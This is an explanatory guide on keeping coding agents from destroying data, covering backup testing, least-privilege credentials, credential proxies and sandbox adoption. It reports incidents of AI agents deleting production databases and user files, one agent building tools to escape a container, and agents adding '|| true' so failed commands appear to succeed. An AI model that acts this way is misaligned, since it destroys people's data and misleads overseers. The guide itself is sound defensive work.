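A backup can fail without anyone noticing, perhaps because a password expired or someone moved the project to a folder that the backup program doesn't copy. The NCSC article *Offline backups in an online world* (James L, 2019) therefore recommends testing backups regularly as well as making them often.

Wunder and colleagues surveyed 1,423 people in Germany, the UK and the US. Of these, 656 had lost data, and 276 of those had tried to restore it from a backup. Only 47% of the 276 had no problems. For 24% the backup was out of date or incomplete, for 16% the restoration failed, 8% could no longer access the backup, and 6% didn't know how to use it.

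Only about a sixth of the participants worked or studied in computing, and most of the losses came from technical faults rather than deletions. Developers probably do better on average, but they have similar trouble. Antipov reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had misidentified as a test database, and that the backups restored only part of the data.

Railway's guide describes how to test a backup with a few commands. The developer creates an empty database, loads the latest export into it with `pg_restore`, compares each table's row count with production, and looks at some recent entries in the most important tables. The guide's row-count query gives estimates, so small differences don't necessarily mean data is missing.

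The guide's commands create the test database on the production server and delete it at the end with `DROP DATABASE`. This is convenient for a careful person, but a wrong name in that command could destroy the real database. Anyone who lets an agent run the test should use a separate server that has no production credentials, such as a PostgreSQL container on a laptop.

To test the file backup, Sam can restore the project to a new folder on another computer and try to start it. This quickly reveals whether a `.env` file is missing or an encryption key exists only on the laptop. Restoring over the original folder would be a mistake, because an incomplete backup could replace good files with old ones.

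Railway suggests recording how long the restoration took and how old the export was. If the restoration took three hours and the export was 20 hours old, a deletion at that moment would have meant losing 20 hours of data and waiting three hours to recover the rest. HYCU recommends repeating the test at least once a quarter, and it's also worth repeating after any change to the project's database or storage.

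## Restricted credentials

A container hides the developer's files from an agent, but it doesn't change what a remote service allows. If the agent has the password for a production database, it can still connect over the internet and run `DROP TABLE customers;`. The database server checks the password and the account's permissions, then deletes the table, as it would for the developer. Backups may restore the data, but a credential without permission to delete tables would have prevented the loss.

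### Remote reach

An agent's remote reach is everything it can change or delete on other computers. To work it out, a developer lists every credential the agent can read and combines what they permit. If the first credential permits the set of actions P₁, the second P₂ and so on, the remote reach is the union of the sets:

R = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

An agent with nine read-only tokens and one administrator key can do anything the administrator key allows. Adding a narrow token doesn't limit the agent unless the developer also removes the broad one.

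Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define almost the same thing under the name "effective authority". Their definition also includes what an agent can do through a tool server that holds a credential the agent never sees. Including this is safer because an agent can do damage with a credential without reading it.

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Few systems achieve this. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs that GitHub runs. Models don't reliably limit themselves either. In a test with 544 scenarios, six of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool over 30% of the time.

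### Three credentials in one settings file

Suppose the `.env` file in Sam's `shop` project contains these lines:

```
GITHUB_TOKEN=...
AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=...
AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY=...
DATABASE_URL=postgresql://owner:...@db.example.com/shop
```

The first line is a classic GitHub token, which works for every repository Sam can access. The two AWS lines form a single administrator key for Sam's Amazon cloud account. The last line contains the address of the production database, which runs in the same account, and the password of the database user that owns the tables.

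| Credential | What an agent could destroy with it | Replacement | What it could still destroy |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Classic GitHub token | Branches in every repository Sam can write to | Token for `shop` only, with an expiry date | Unprotected branches in `shop` |
| Cloud administrator key | Servers, databases, stored files and any backups that aren't locked | Role without delete rights | Files it is allowed to overwrite |
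| Production database address | Every table | Test database, or a read-only user | Test data, or nothing |

According to Parkinson and colleagues, a classic token with full repository access gives an agent about 40 tools through GitHub's MCP server, 16 of which can write. If the token's owner can write to 50 repositories, the agent has up to 16 × 50 = 800 combinations of write tool and repository. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools.

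GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which Sam can limit to chosen repositories and permissions. An agent that writes code needs permission to change the contents of `shop`. The same permission lets it delete branches and force-push, so Sam should protect `main` as well.

Sam can replace the cloud administrator key with a role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. AWS sorts every action into one of five classes (List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management), and deletions come under Write. No single setting blocks all deletions, and forbidding every action with "Delete" in its name would miss `TerminateInstances`, which destroys a server, and `PutObject`, which uploads a file and can replace an existing one. It's safer to start with read permissions and add specific actions as tasks require them.

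**The database address.** For most programming tasks, a test database full of invented orders is enough, and it doesn't matter much if the agent deletes them. Sometimes the agent has to look at real data, for instance to find out why a customer's order failed. Sam can then create a read-only user in PostgreSQL:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
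GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
```

In PostgreSQL, a user granted only `SELECT` can read rows but not change them, and only a table's owner or an administrator can drop the table. PostgreSQL also has a read-only mode for connections, but an agent can switch it off with one command, so this mode can't replace a restricted user.

Replacing only two of the three credentials would leave the production database exposed. If Sam keeps the administrator key, the agent can delete the whole database server without logging in to the database. Sam also has to cancel the old credentials on each service, because copies may remain in logs, backups or the git history.

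### Short lifetimes and separate identities

Credentials can expire much sooner than most developers' tokens. A GitHub App, which gives a program its own access to GitHub, can issue tokens that last one hour and work only for named repositories. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a service that issues a new credential for each task. Each credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many computers, and 900 seconds on AWS, the minimum AWS allows.

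A short credential lifetime does little to prevent a mistake during the task, since a deletion can take only seconds. The main benefit of expiry is that forgotten credentials stop working. If the token in the PocketOS incident had lasted only an hour, it would probably have expired long before the agent found it.

Giving the agent its own account or role is useful even if it has the same permissions as the developer's. The service's logs then show which changes the agent made, and the developer can cancel the agent's access without losing their own. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the lack of a separate identity among four weaknesses behind recent incidents. The others are secrets that any program on the machine can read, safeguards that run inside the agent they are meant to restrict, and permissions that are far too broad.

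These weaknesses are common. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a login standard that supports limited, expiring access. Researchers have paid the problem little attention. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, has only two papers in its category on how agents get scoped, revocable credentials.

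### Keys the agent never sees

A credential proxy is a program outside the isolated environment that adds a key to the agent's requests. Docker's *Credentials* explains how this works in Docker Sandboxes:

1. The developer stores the real key on the host.
2. The agent sends a request to a service such as GitHub, with a placeholder where the key should be.
3. The proxy intercepts the request, finds the key that matches the destination, and puts it in place of the placeholder.
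4. GitHub receives an ordinary request with a valid key and sends back the answer.

The agent can't print the key in a log or commit it to a repository, and it can't use the key once it loses access to the proxy. KVM-Agent gives weaker protection. It keeps account passwords on the host but puts usable tokens in the virtual machine.

A proxy doesn't prevent an agent from misusing an action that the key permits. If Sam stores the administrator key in a proxy and the agent sends AWS a request to delete the production database, the proxy adds the key and AWS deletes the database. Docker's instructions for GitHub have the same weakness, because they supply the proxy with the token from the developer's own GitHub login. The agent never sees the token but can do anything it permits. Sam should instead give the proxy a token limited to `shop`.

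Some proxies also check what the agent is trying to do. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic's proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after verifying that the agent is pushing only to the branch set for that session. A mistaken force-push to `main` would therefore fail. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends keeping the key away from the model and deciding separately whether to allow the action. A list of permitted web addresses usually isn't precise enough for that decision, because many services accept reads and deletions at the same address.

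Proxies have some practical limits too:

- Docker makes stored secrets available to all future sandboxes by default, according to Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools*. A key that Sam stores for one project will also work in the next, unless Sam ties it to a single sandbox with `--sandbox`.
- Docker's *Manage credentials* describes an option called `passthrough`, which sends a real login token into the sandbox.
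- Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy has to decrypt a request before it can add a key. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that the agent's environment must then trust the proxy's own certificate, which takes extra work to set up.
- Database clients generally don't send web requests, so a web proxy can't add a database password.

For databases, the developer can run a tool server outside the isolated environment. The agent sends it a query, and the server logs in to the database, runs the query and returns the result. The server should log in as a read-only user, or the agent could delete a table by sending `DROP TABLE`.

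### Protection on the service itself

Many cloud services offer deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletions until someone turns it off. *Claude Code wiped entire production database* quotes the operator of DataTalksClub, an online course platform whose production database Claude Code deleted with a command in Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a set of files. The platform lost 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboards, along with its automatic snapshots. Deletion protection would probably have made the command fail.

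The setting helps much less if the agent's role can change it, because the agent can turn it off and try again. It also typically applies only to the database server as a whole, so database permissions have to prevent an agent that logs in from dropping every table.

The agent can prepare the most dangerous changes and leave a person to run them with a credential the agent doesn't have. For example, `terraform plan` lists what Terraform would create and delete without doing either. The reviewer might read one such list a day, whereas a developer may get hundreds of approval prompts. Even if the agent runs without prompts, it can't make the change without the reviewer. Ganesan proposes sending requests for risky actions to the developer's phone, with each approval covering one exact action, but hasn't built a full version yet.

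### The July 2026 database

On July 28, 2026, a coding agent wiped the live database of a developer's personal website after treating it as disposable. Antipov reports that the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database, hosted by Supabase, while reworking some pages. The agent had permission to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content.

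The project used Prisma, a program that helps applications work with databases. Developers change a database's structure through migrations, files of commands that run in a fixed order. To plan a new migration, the project's version of Prisma could replay the old ones in a "shadow database", a scratch copy that shows what the structure should be.

Claude ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the production database's address as the shadow database. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a Prisma post, Madden (2026) explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database without asking at the start of every run, because that database is supposed to be empty. The command emptied all 22 tables. Prisma then began rebuilding the structure from outdated migrations that lacked the tables for blog posts and API keys, so those two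 tables disappeared altogether.

A few minutes later, Claude stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The losses included nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with users, reviews and likes. Backups restored only part of the data, and the developer reconstructed more from other sources. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), most of the content was eventually recovered or rebuilt.

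An approval prompt might not have helped much. `diff` sounds like a harmless comparison, and nothing in the command refers to deletion. The developer would have noticed the problem only by recognising the production address and knowing what Prisma does to a shadow database.

A read-only database user would have prevented the loss even if no one noticed the mistake, because the database would have refused to drop the tables. But the agent's task included repairs, so it needed write access to some database. If the developer had given it just a test database's address, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data. The developer could then have applied the finished migration to production themselves.

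Madden blames the tools instead: "These catastrophic failures aren't really agent failures." Prisma 8 has no shadow database or reset command, and its migrations won't run on a database that isn't in the expected state. Prisma has an interest in promoting its new version, but these changes remove the cause of the July loss. They would also help in another case Madden mentions, in which an agent given a request about one field dropped 87 tables because the `.env` file pointed to production. Command-line programs often make such errors easier by naming the override option, such as `--force`, in the warning itself.

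Giving an agent the production password would be risky even with a safer Prisma because, as Madden concedes, no tool can stop a process that has the password from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma plans to offer a service that tests a migration on a copy of the production database, backs up the original and then applies the change, so the agent never needs the database password. The agent could still ask the service to apply a bad migration, so someone would have to review the request.

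### Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make changes and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and called this and a second outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

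Amazon published a reply saying that the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It attributed the interruption to "user error" rather than AI, arguing that a misconfigured role could have led to the same result with any tool or with manual work. The company said no customers had asked about the interruption and denied that AWS had suffered a second one. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

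A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected". By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but neither Amazon nor the Financial Times's sources say whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned off the prompts.

The two accounts are mostly compatible, since Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment and agrees that the permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but an engineer fixing a small problem is unlikely to delete a live environment. Excess permissions may therefore do no harm for years until an agent uses them. Under either account, a role that couldn't delete the environment would have prevented the outage.

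Docker's much more detailed version includes the engineer's request and the options Kiro considered, details that go well beyond what Amazon or the press reports support. Docker also links the case to outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, which it attributes to AI-written code. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that AI wasn't the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone removed the reference before a meeting.

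After the December interruption, Amazon began requiring peer review for production access. A second person can catch a bad plan, but The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Reviewers can also approve carelessly, so the role still needs narrower permissions.

### Forgotten keys

Developers can overlook some credentials when restricting an agent's access. Anthropic's guide lists files that commonly contain them, including `.env`, `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.git-credentials`, `~/.kube/config` and `.npmrc`. An agent can still read these files through a read-only mount or in a sandbox that restricts only writing. Because Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't cover the harness's `Read` tool, Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* adds permission rules that block that tool from reading folders such as `~/.aws`.

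Agents sometimes come across credentials while looking for something else. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer and exposed live passwords.

Harnesses can also copy keys. If a command contains a password and the user chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code may save the whole command, including the password, in a settings file. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets that such approvals had put in 1,994 GitHub repositories.

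Before starting an agent, a developer can open a shell in the agent's environment and look for these files. In bash, `compgen -e` lists the names of environment variables without showing their values, so it's safe to run while sharing a screen. Any variable with `TOKEN`, `KEY` or `URL` in its name is worth checking.

### All-powerful tokens and missing permissions

Some services don't offer narrow tokens, or offer them for only some features. GitHub acknowledges that its fine-grained tokens don't yet support everything classic tokens do. A developer who needs one of the missing features can create a second GitHub account with access to a single repository, then make a classic token from that account, so the token works only for that repository. If a hosting company's tokens control everything in an account, the developer can similarly use a separate account that holds only test servers. If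 neither a narrow token nor a separate account is possible, the developer can withhold the token from the agent and do that part of the job by hand.

A more common problem is that the next task needs a permission the developer has withheld. An agent that summarises issues only has to read them, but fixing a failing build requires writing code, and the following task may involve another repository. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from each task, so that an agent fixing a failing test can't also change how the company releases its software. But it can be hard to tell in advance what a task will require, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such systems partly by how often they block legitimate work and how much they burden the user.

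Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege" as a compromise. The agent starts with a few permissions and can get others for a limited time. Each temporary permission uses up part of a budget, and more powerful ones use more. A separate program enforces the limits and revokes the temporary permissions when the time or the budget runs out.

In their example, an agent fixing a build borrows permission to read the code, borrows permission to write six minutes later, and returns both after another six minutes. This costs 93 units, while borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. The figures come from a simulation with invented prices, and the researchers haven't tested whether real models would try to save their budget. They also accept that a budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but not how much harm it does in that time, so their example doesn't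 offer permission to delete repositories at any price.

Until something like this exists, a developer can issue a broader credential for one task and cancel it afterwards. Refusing the permission is also risky, because the agent may look for another token, as one did at PocketOS.

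## What isolation costs and how many developers use it

Most sandboxes, containers and virtual machines for coding agents are free, but setting them up takes time and they can break a developer's usual tools. Fewer than 40% of respondents with coding agents were using isolation in the one 2026 survey that asked about it in detail.

### The SideKernel survey

Prasakis, who built the SideKernel sandbox for Macs, first surveyed 80 people online. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) currently isolated them, 7 (10.3%) had stopped, and 35 (51.5%) had never done so. Those 26 most often used Docker Sandboxes (12 people), a full virtual machine (9) or a process sandbox called nono (7). Two kept a separate computer for the agent.

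The 33 current and former users could tick any number of difficulties:

| Difficulty | People, out of 33 |
| :- | :- |
| Setting everything up again (shell, tools, logins) | 8 |
| Networking, including access to local test websites | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Installation | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |
| Crashes | 3 |
| Wrong operating system, such as Linux on a Mac | 3 |
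| Usual tools not working inside | 2 |

Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Six of the seven former users said the security benefit hadn't been worth the effort.

Of the 35 people who had never used isolation, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options, and 9 thought it wasn't worth the effort. Only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Prasakis designed SideKernel to be easy to use, but that won't help people who have never considered isolation. A harness that turns its sandbox on by default would protect them.

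Another seven of the 35 said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. If those sandboxes were on, their agents were isolated too, and the share of developers using isolation rises to 33 of 68, or 48.5%. But 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off until the user enables it, so some of the seven may have had less protection than they thought.

Prasakis found respondents through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's online forums and chat channels. A third worked in cybersecurity, and only 14 of the 68 described themselves as software developers or engineers. Prasakis treats the results as informal signals and expects the true rate of sandbox use to be much lower. Even if the sample had been random, 26 out of 68 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 50%.

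### Larger surveys and default settings

Larger surveys from 2026 have better samples but don't measure isolation. JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) covers over 15,000 professional developers, with regional quotas and weights to correct for respondents' unusual familiarity with JetBrains products. On average, developers said that agents wrote about 47% of their code without help, and about 22% of developers put the figure above 80%.

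Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that, in an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to their systems. Approval prompts alone can block such changes, so the 60% figure doesn't show how many used a sandbox. The 203-developer survey, in which 53% restricted their agents' access, doesn't show this either. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) also finds that human approval and limited permissions are the most common safeguards, but it covers agents that teams build, which may not run on a developer's own machine.

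Some developers have a sandbox without having chosen one. According to Zhong and colleagues, Codex and Cursor sandbox shell commands by default, while Gemini CLI and Copilot leave sandboxing to the user. The code editor Zed now also sandboxes its agent's terminal by default. Of the 68 agent users in Prasakis's survey, 26 used Codex, and some of those 26 may have answered "never" even though they worked in a sandbox every day.

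### What stops working inside

Phone apps are often hard to run in a container. Code with Andrea's *How to Safely Run AI Agents Like Cursor and Claude Code* explains how to set up a dev container for Flutter, a toolkit for building phone apps. The agent can write code and run tests in the container, but the developer can't see the app there. The container runs Linux, while the iPhone simulator needs macOS, and the guide's setup doesn't include the Android tools or a browser.

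The guide suggests opening the project in two editor windows, one in the container for the agent and one on the host for running the app. Code the agent wrote then runs on the host without the container's protection. The developer also has to log in to Claude again, reinstall the editor's extensions and set the editor's Flutter path to the one in the container.

Zhong and colleagues collected a report of a similar problem with graphics cards. Codex's sandbox blocked access to the card, so users had to turn off all of the sandbox's protection to run machine-learning programs.

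**Slow shared folders** can make even trivial commands hang. In *Sandboxed shell commands intermittently hang indefinitely*, a Cursor user running the agent in a dev container on Docker Desktop reports that about a third of its sandboxed commands never finished, including `echo`, which only prints text. Cursor replied that its sandbox scans the project before each command, and that this scan can stall on folders shared from the host.

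Cursor suggested turning the sandbox off or cloning the repository into the container's own storage. Cloning is the better choice because it also protects the developer's copy.

In *Documentation feedback*, from June 2026, a user named Simon reports that Cursor's sandbox took several minutes to run `whoami`, which prints the name of the current account. In a test project with several hundred thousand empty files, the command took 15 seconds to almost a minute. At 15 seconds each, 200 commands would add 50 minutes to a task. Simon first blamed a wildcard in the list of files hidden from the agent, but the test didn't confirm this, and Cursor's staff couldn't reproduce the delay.

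Docker says that an agent in Docker Sandboxes gets only the settings stored in the project, not the personal settings that the developer keeps on the host, such as those in `~/.cursor`. Developers who want the agent to follow their personal instructions have to copy them into each sandbox or move them into the project.

Anthropic says that among its own products, a process sandbox adds little delay, while a container has to start and a full virtual machine has to boot, but it gives no timings. Each container or virtual machine may also need its own packages and database, on top of the disk space for extra worktrees or clones. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

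An agent may also spend time trying to get around its restrictions. In *Ask HN*, m-hodges asked Hacker News users how they sandbox coding agents. One commenter had deliberately given Claude tasks that conflicted with a container's restrictions, and said Claude had downloaded the tools for the Rust programming language and built its own networking software to get around them. Another had seen agents add `|| true` to commands, which makes a failed command report success. A developer who sees only the final status could then believe that blocked work was finished.

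### Developers who find it easy

About a dozen people in the Hacker News thread described isolating their agents, and they used almost as many different methods. One creates a Linux account for each project and has to log in to the agent separately from each one. Another likes a lightweight sandbox built on bubblewrap, which shows the agent only the current folder and some caches and starts much faster than Docker. A Mac user who needs Apple's programming tools and the iPhone simulator built two sandboxes, one with a restricted account and one with a macOS virtual machine. They mostly use the account because it is easier to set up and avoids the virtual machine's overhead.

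In *Running Claude Code Without Guardrails*, the game developer thebrandonwu reports little trouble after some initial work. One command, `./dev`, checks that the databases are running, rebuilds the container if its description has changed, and starts Claude without approval prompts. Running it again in another terminal adds a second Claude to the same container almost instantly. Up to four work there at once, sharing installed packages and a database. This saves memory and disk space, but one agent may reset the others' test data.

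Pasting screenshots into the container didn't work, so thebrandonwu runs a small web server on the host and gives Claude the address of each image. Claude can download a copy this way but can't delete the original. thebrandonwu claims "zero risk to my host machine", but this overlooks the risk to the mounted repository.

Five people in the thread used no sandbox. Three approved commands instead, and the other two relied on backups. One of the two lets Claude run without approval prompts on a Mac with Time Machine, Apple's backup program. In their worst incident, Claude backed up a database, deleted the original, and then ran `git clean`, which deleted the backup as well. They still trust Claude about as much as themselves. The other keeps hourly backups on several remote servers and considers sandboxes a waste of time.

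A third commenter asked how anyone would notice that an agent working on one project had deleted an old folder of holiday photographs. Someone replied that agents don't commonly delete unrelated folders. However, Codex did delete one user's photographs from another drive.

### SideKernel's capability tests

Prasakis turned the three most common complaints into 23 tests and compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes for Macs. A sixth product, VibeBox, would not run on either of two Macs.

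| Type of test | SideKernel | Docker Sandboxes | Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| File sharing (9 tests) | 8 | 6 | 5 each |
| Networking (5) | 3 | 5 | 3 each |
| Set-up (9) | 8 | 8 | 4 each |
| Total (23) | 19 | 19 | 12 each |

A product passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task, however awkward. For example, SideKernel automatically makes a test website inside the sandbox available in the host's browser, and Docker Sandboxes do it with one command. Three other products can do it only if the developer lists the website's port before starting the sandbox, which is annoying for anyone who doesn't yet know which ports the project will use.

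The tests therefore measure features rather than ease of use. Prasakis recorded the number of extra steps separately, but that number didn't affect the scores. Every test has equal weight, so pasting an image into Claude counts as much as editing the project's files. None of the tests measured speed or memory use.

Prasakis built SideKernel, one of the two winners, and he chose the tests and ran them alone. He set the pass criteria in advance and discloses the conflict of interest, but his choice of tests still favoured his own product. For instance, only SideKernel passed both clipboard tests, and clipboards weren't among the difficulties listed in the survey.

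At least one inconsistency in Prasakis's scoring favours his competitors. The full definition of one file-sharing test requires the user to bring in an outside file without typing a command on the host. Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM all passed, although Prasakis notes that each needs such a command. Under that definition, Docker Sandboxes would score 18 and the other two 11 each.

All five products failed a test of whether programs in the sandbox are notified when a developer edits a file on the host. Many development tools wait for this notification before they reload a website or rerun tests, so the developer may have to restart them by hand. Edits that the agent makes inside the sandbox don't have to cross from the host, which may be why thebrandonwu sees Claude's changes to the game almost instantly.

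### How a blocked build leaves the agent unprotected

These costs can remove the protection completely. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports, out of 290, in which a sandbox didn't fit the work. The problem often develops like this:

1. The agent runs a build or a test suite, and the sandbox blocks something it needs.
2. The harness offers to run the command again outside the sandbox.
3. The user agrees, but the next command fails for the same reason and the harness asks again.
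4. The user turns the sandbox off for everything.

Codex's sandbox on macOS blocked the popular test programs Vitest and Jest. Users responded by running Codex with `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, which turns off both the sandbox and the approval prompts. The agent could then run the tests, but it could also delete users' home directories without asking.

Other users had to give up the sandbox because it didn't work on their computers. Codex crashed on Linux systems whose kernels didn't support Landlock, and on one Windows computer every sandboxed command failed with an "access denied" error. Another Windows user gave the Codex app full access and lost over 370 GB of files outside the project, and at least eight others reported similar losses. The sandbox's faults gave Windows users a strong reason to choose full access, but nobody has shown that these users chose it for that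 reason.

The link is clearer in a Cursor case. A user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Delete protection is a rule in the harness rather than a sandbox, but the user made the same mistake of removing protection from all files when only a few needed an exception.

The 41 reports also include cases where the sandbox was too loose, and Zhong and colleagues don't give separate totals, so 41 is not the number of people who turned a sandbox off.

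Narrower exceptions would prevent some of these losses. In Zed, an agent can request a particular permission temporarily if it gives a reason, but it can't request write access to the `.git` folder. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex also makes `.git` read-only, even inside a writable project. Either rule would have stopped the `rm -rf` that destroyed 76 unpushed commits. But the agent then can't commit inside the sandbox, so the developer has to make the commits or let Codex leave the sandbox for each one.

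Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes the same compromise as in Claude Code's sandbox, where commands run automatically but can't access the network. If the agent has to download packages, the developer soon has to approve exceptions again.

### Whether the saved time pays for the effort

Isolation can save developers time as well as take it up. For example, Anthropic's sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. None of these studies measured the hours this saved, the time developers spent on set-up, or the work they lost to blocked commands. A rough calculation with invented figures shows what determines whether isolation saves time overall.

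Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day and spends 10 seconds on each. Removing 84 of them saves 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. If the sandbox needs 4 minutes of attention a day, the net saving is 10 minutes, and the developer recovers a four-hour set-up after 24 working days. If the developer gets only 20 prompts a day, removing the same share saves less than 3 minutes, which doesn't make up for the 4 minutes of daily attention, so the set-up time is never recovered.

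The real time saving could be much larger for long tasks, because an agent that asks a question while the developer is at lunch may wait an hour for the answer. It could also be smaller for developers who already see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and auto mode reduces prompts without a sandbox. Developers who have already turned prompts off save no time.

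For that last group, isolation is worth the effort only if it prevents losses. In the example, four hours of set-up and 4 minutes on each of 230 working days add up to about 19 hours in the first year. If a developer would lose 100 hours of work in an accident, the sandbox has to reduce the yearly chance of one by about 19 percentage points to break even. A built-in sandbox that takes one hour a year has to reduce it by only one point. Nobody knows the risk, but the easiest sandboxes need to prevent very few accidents to be worthwhile, especially on a computer that holds the only copy of someone's family photographs.
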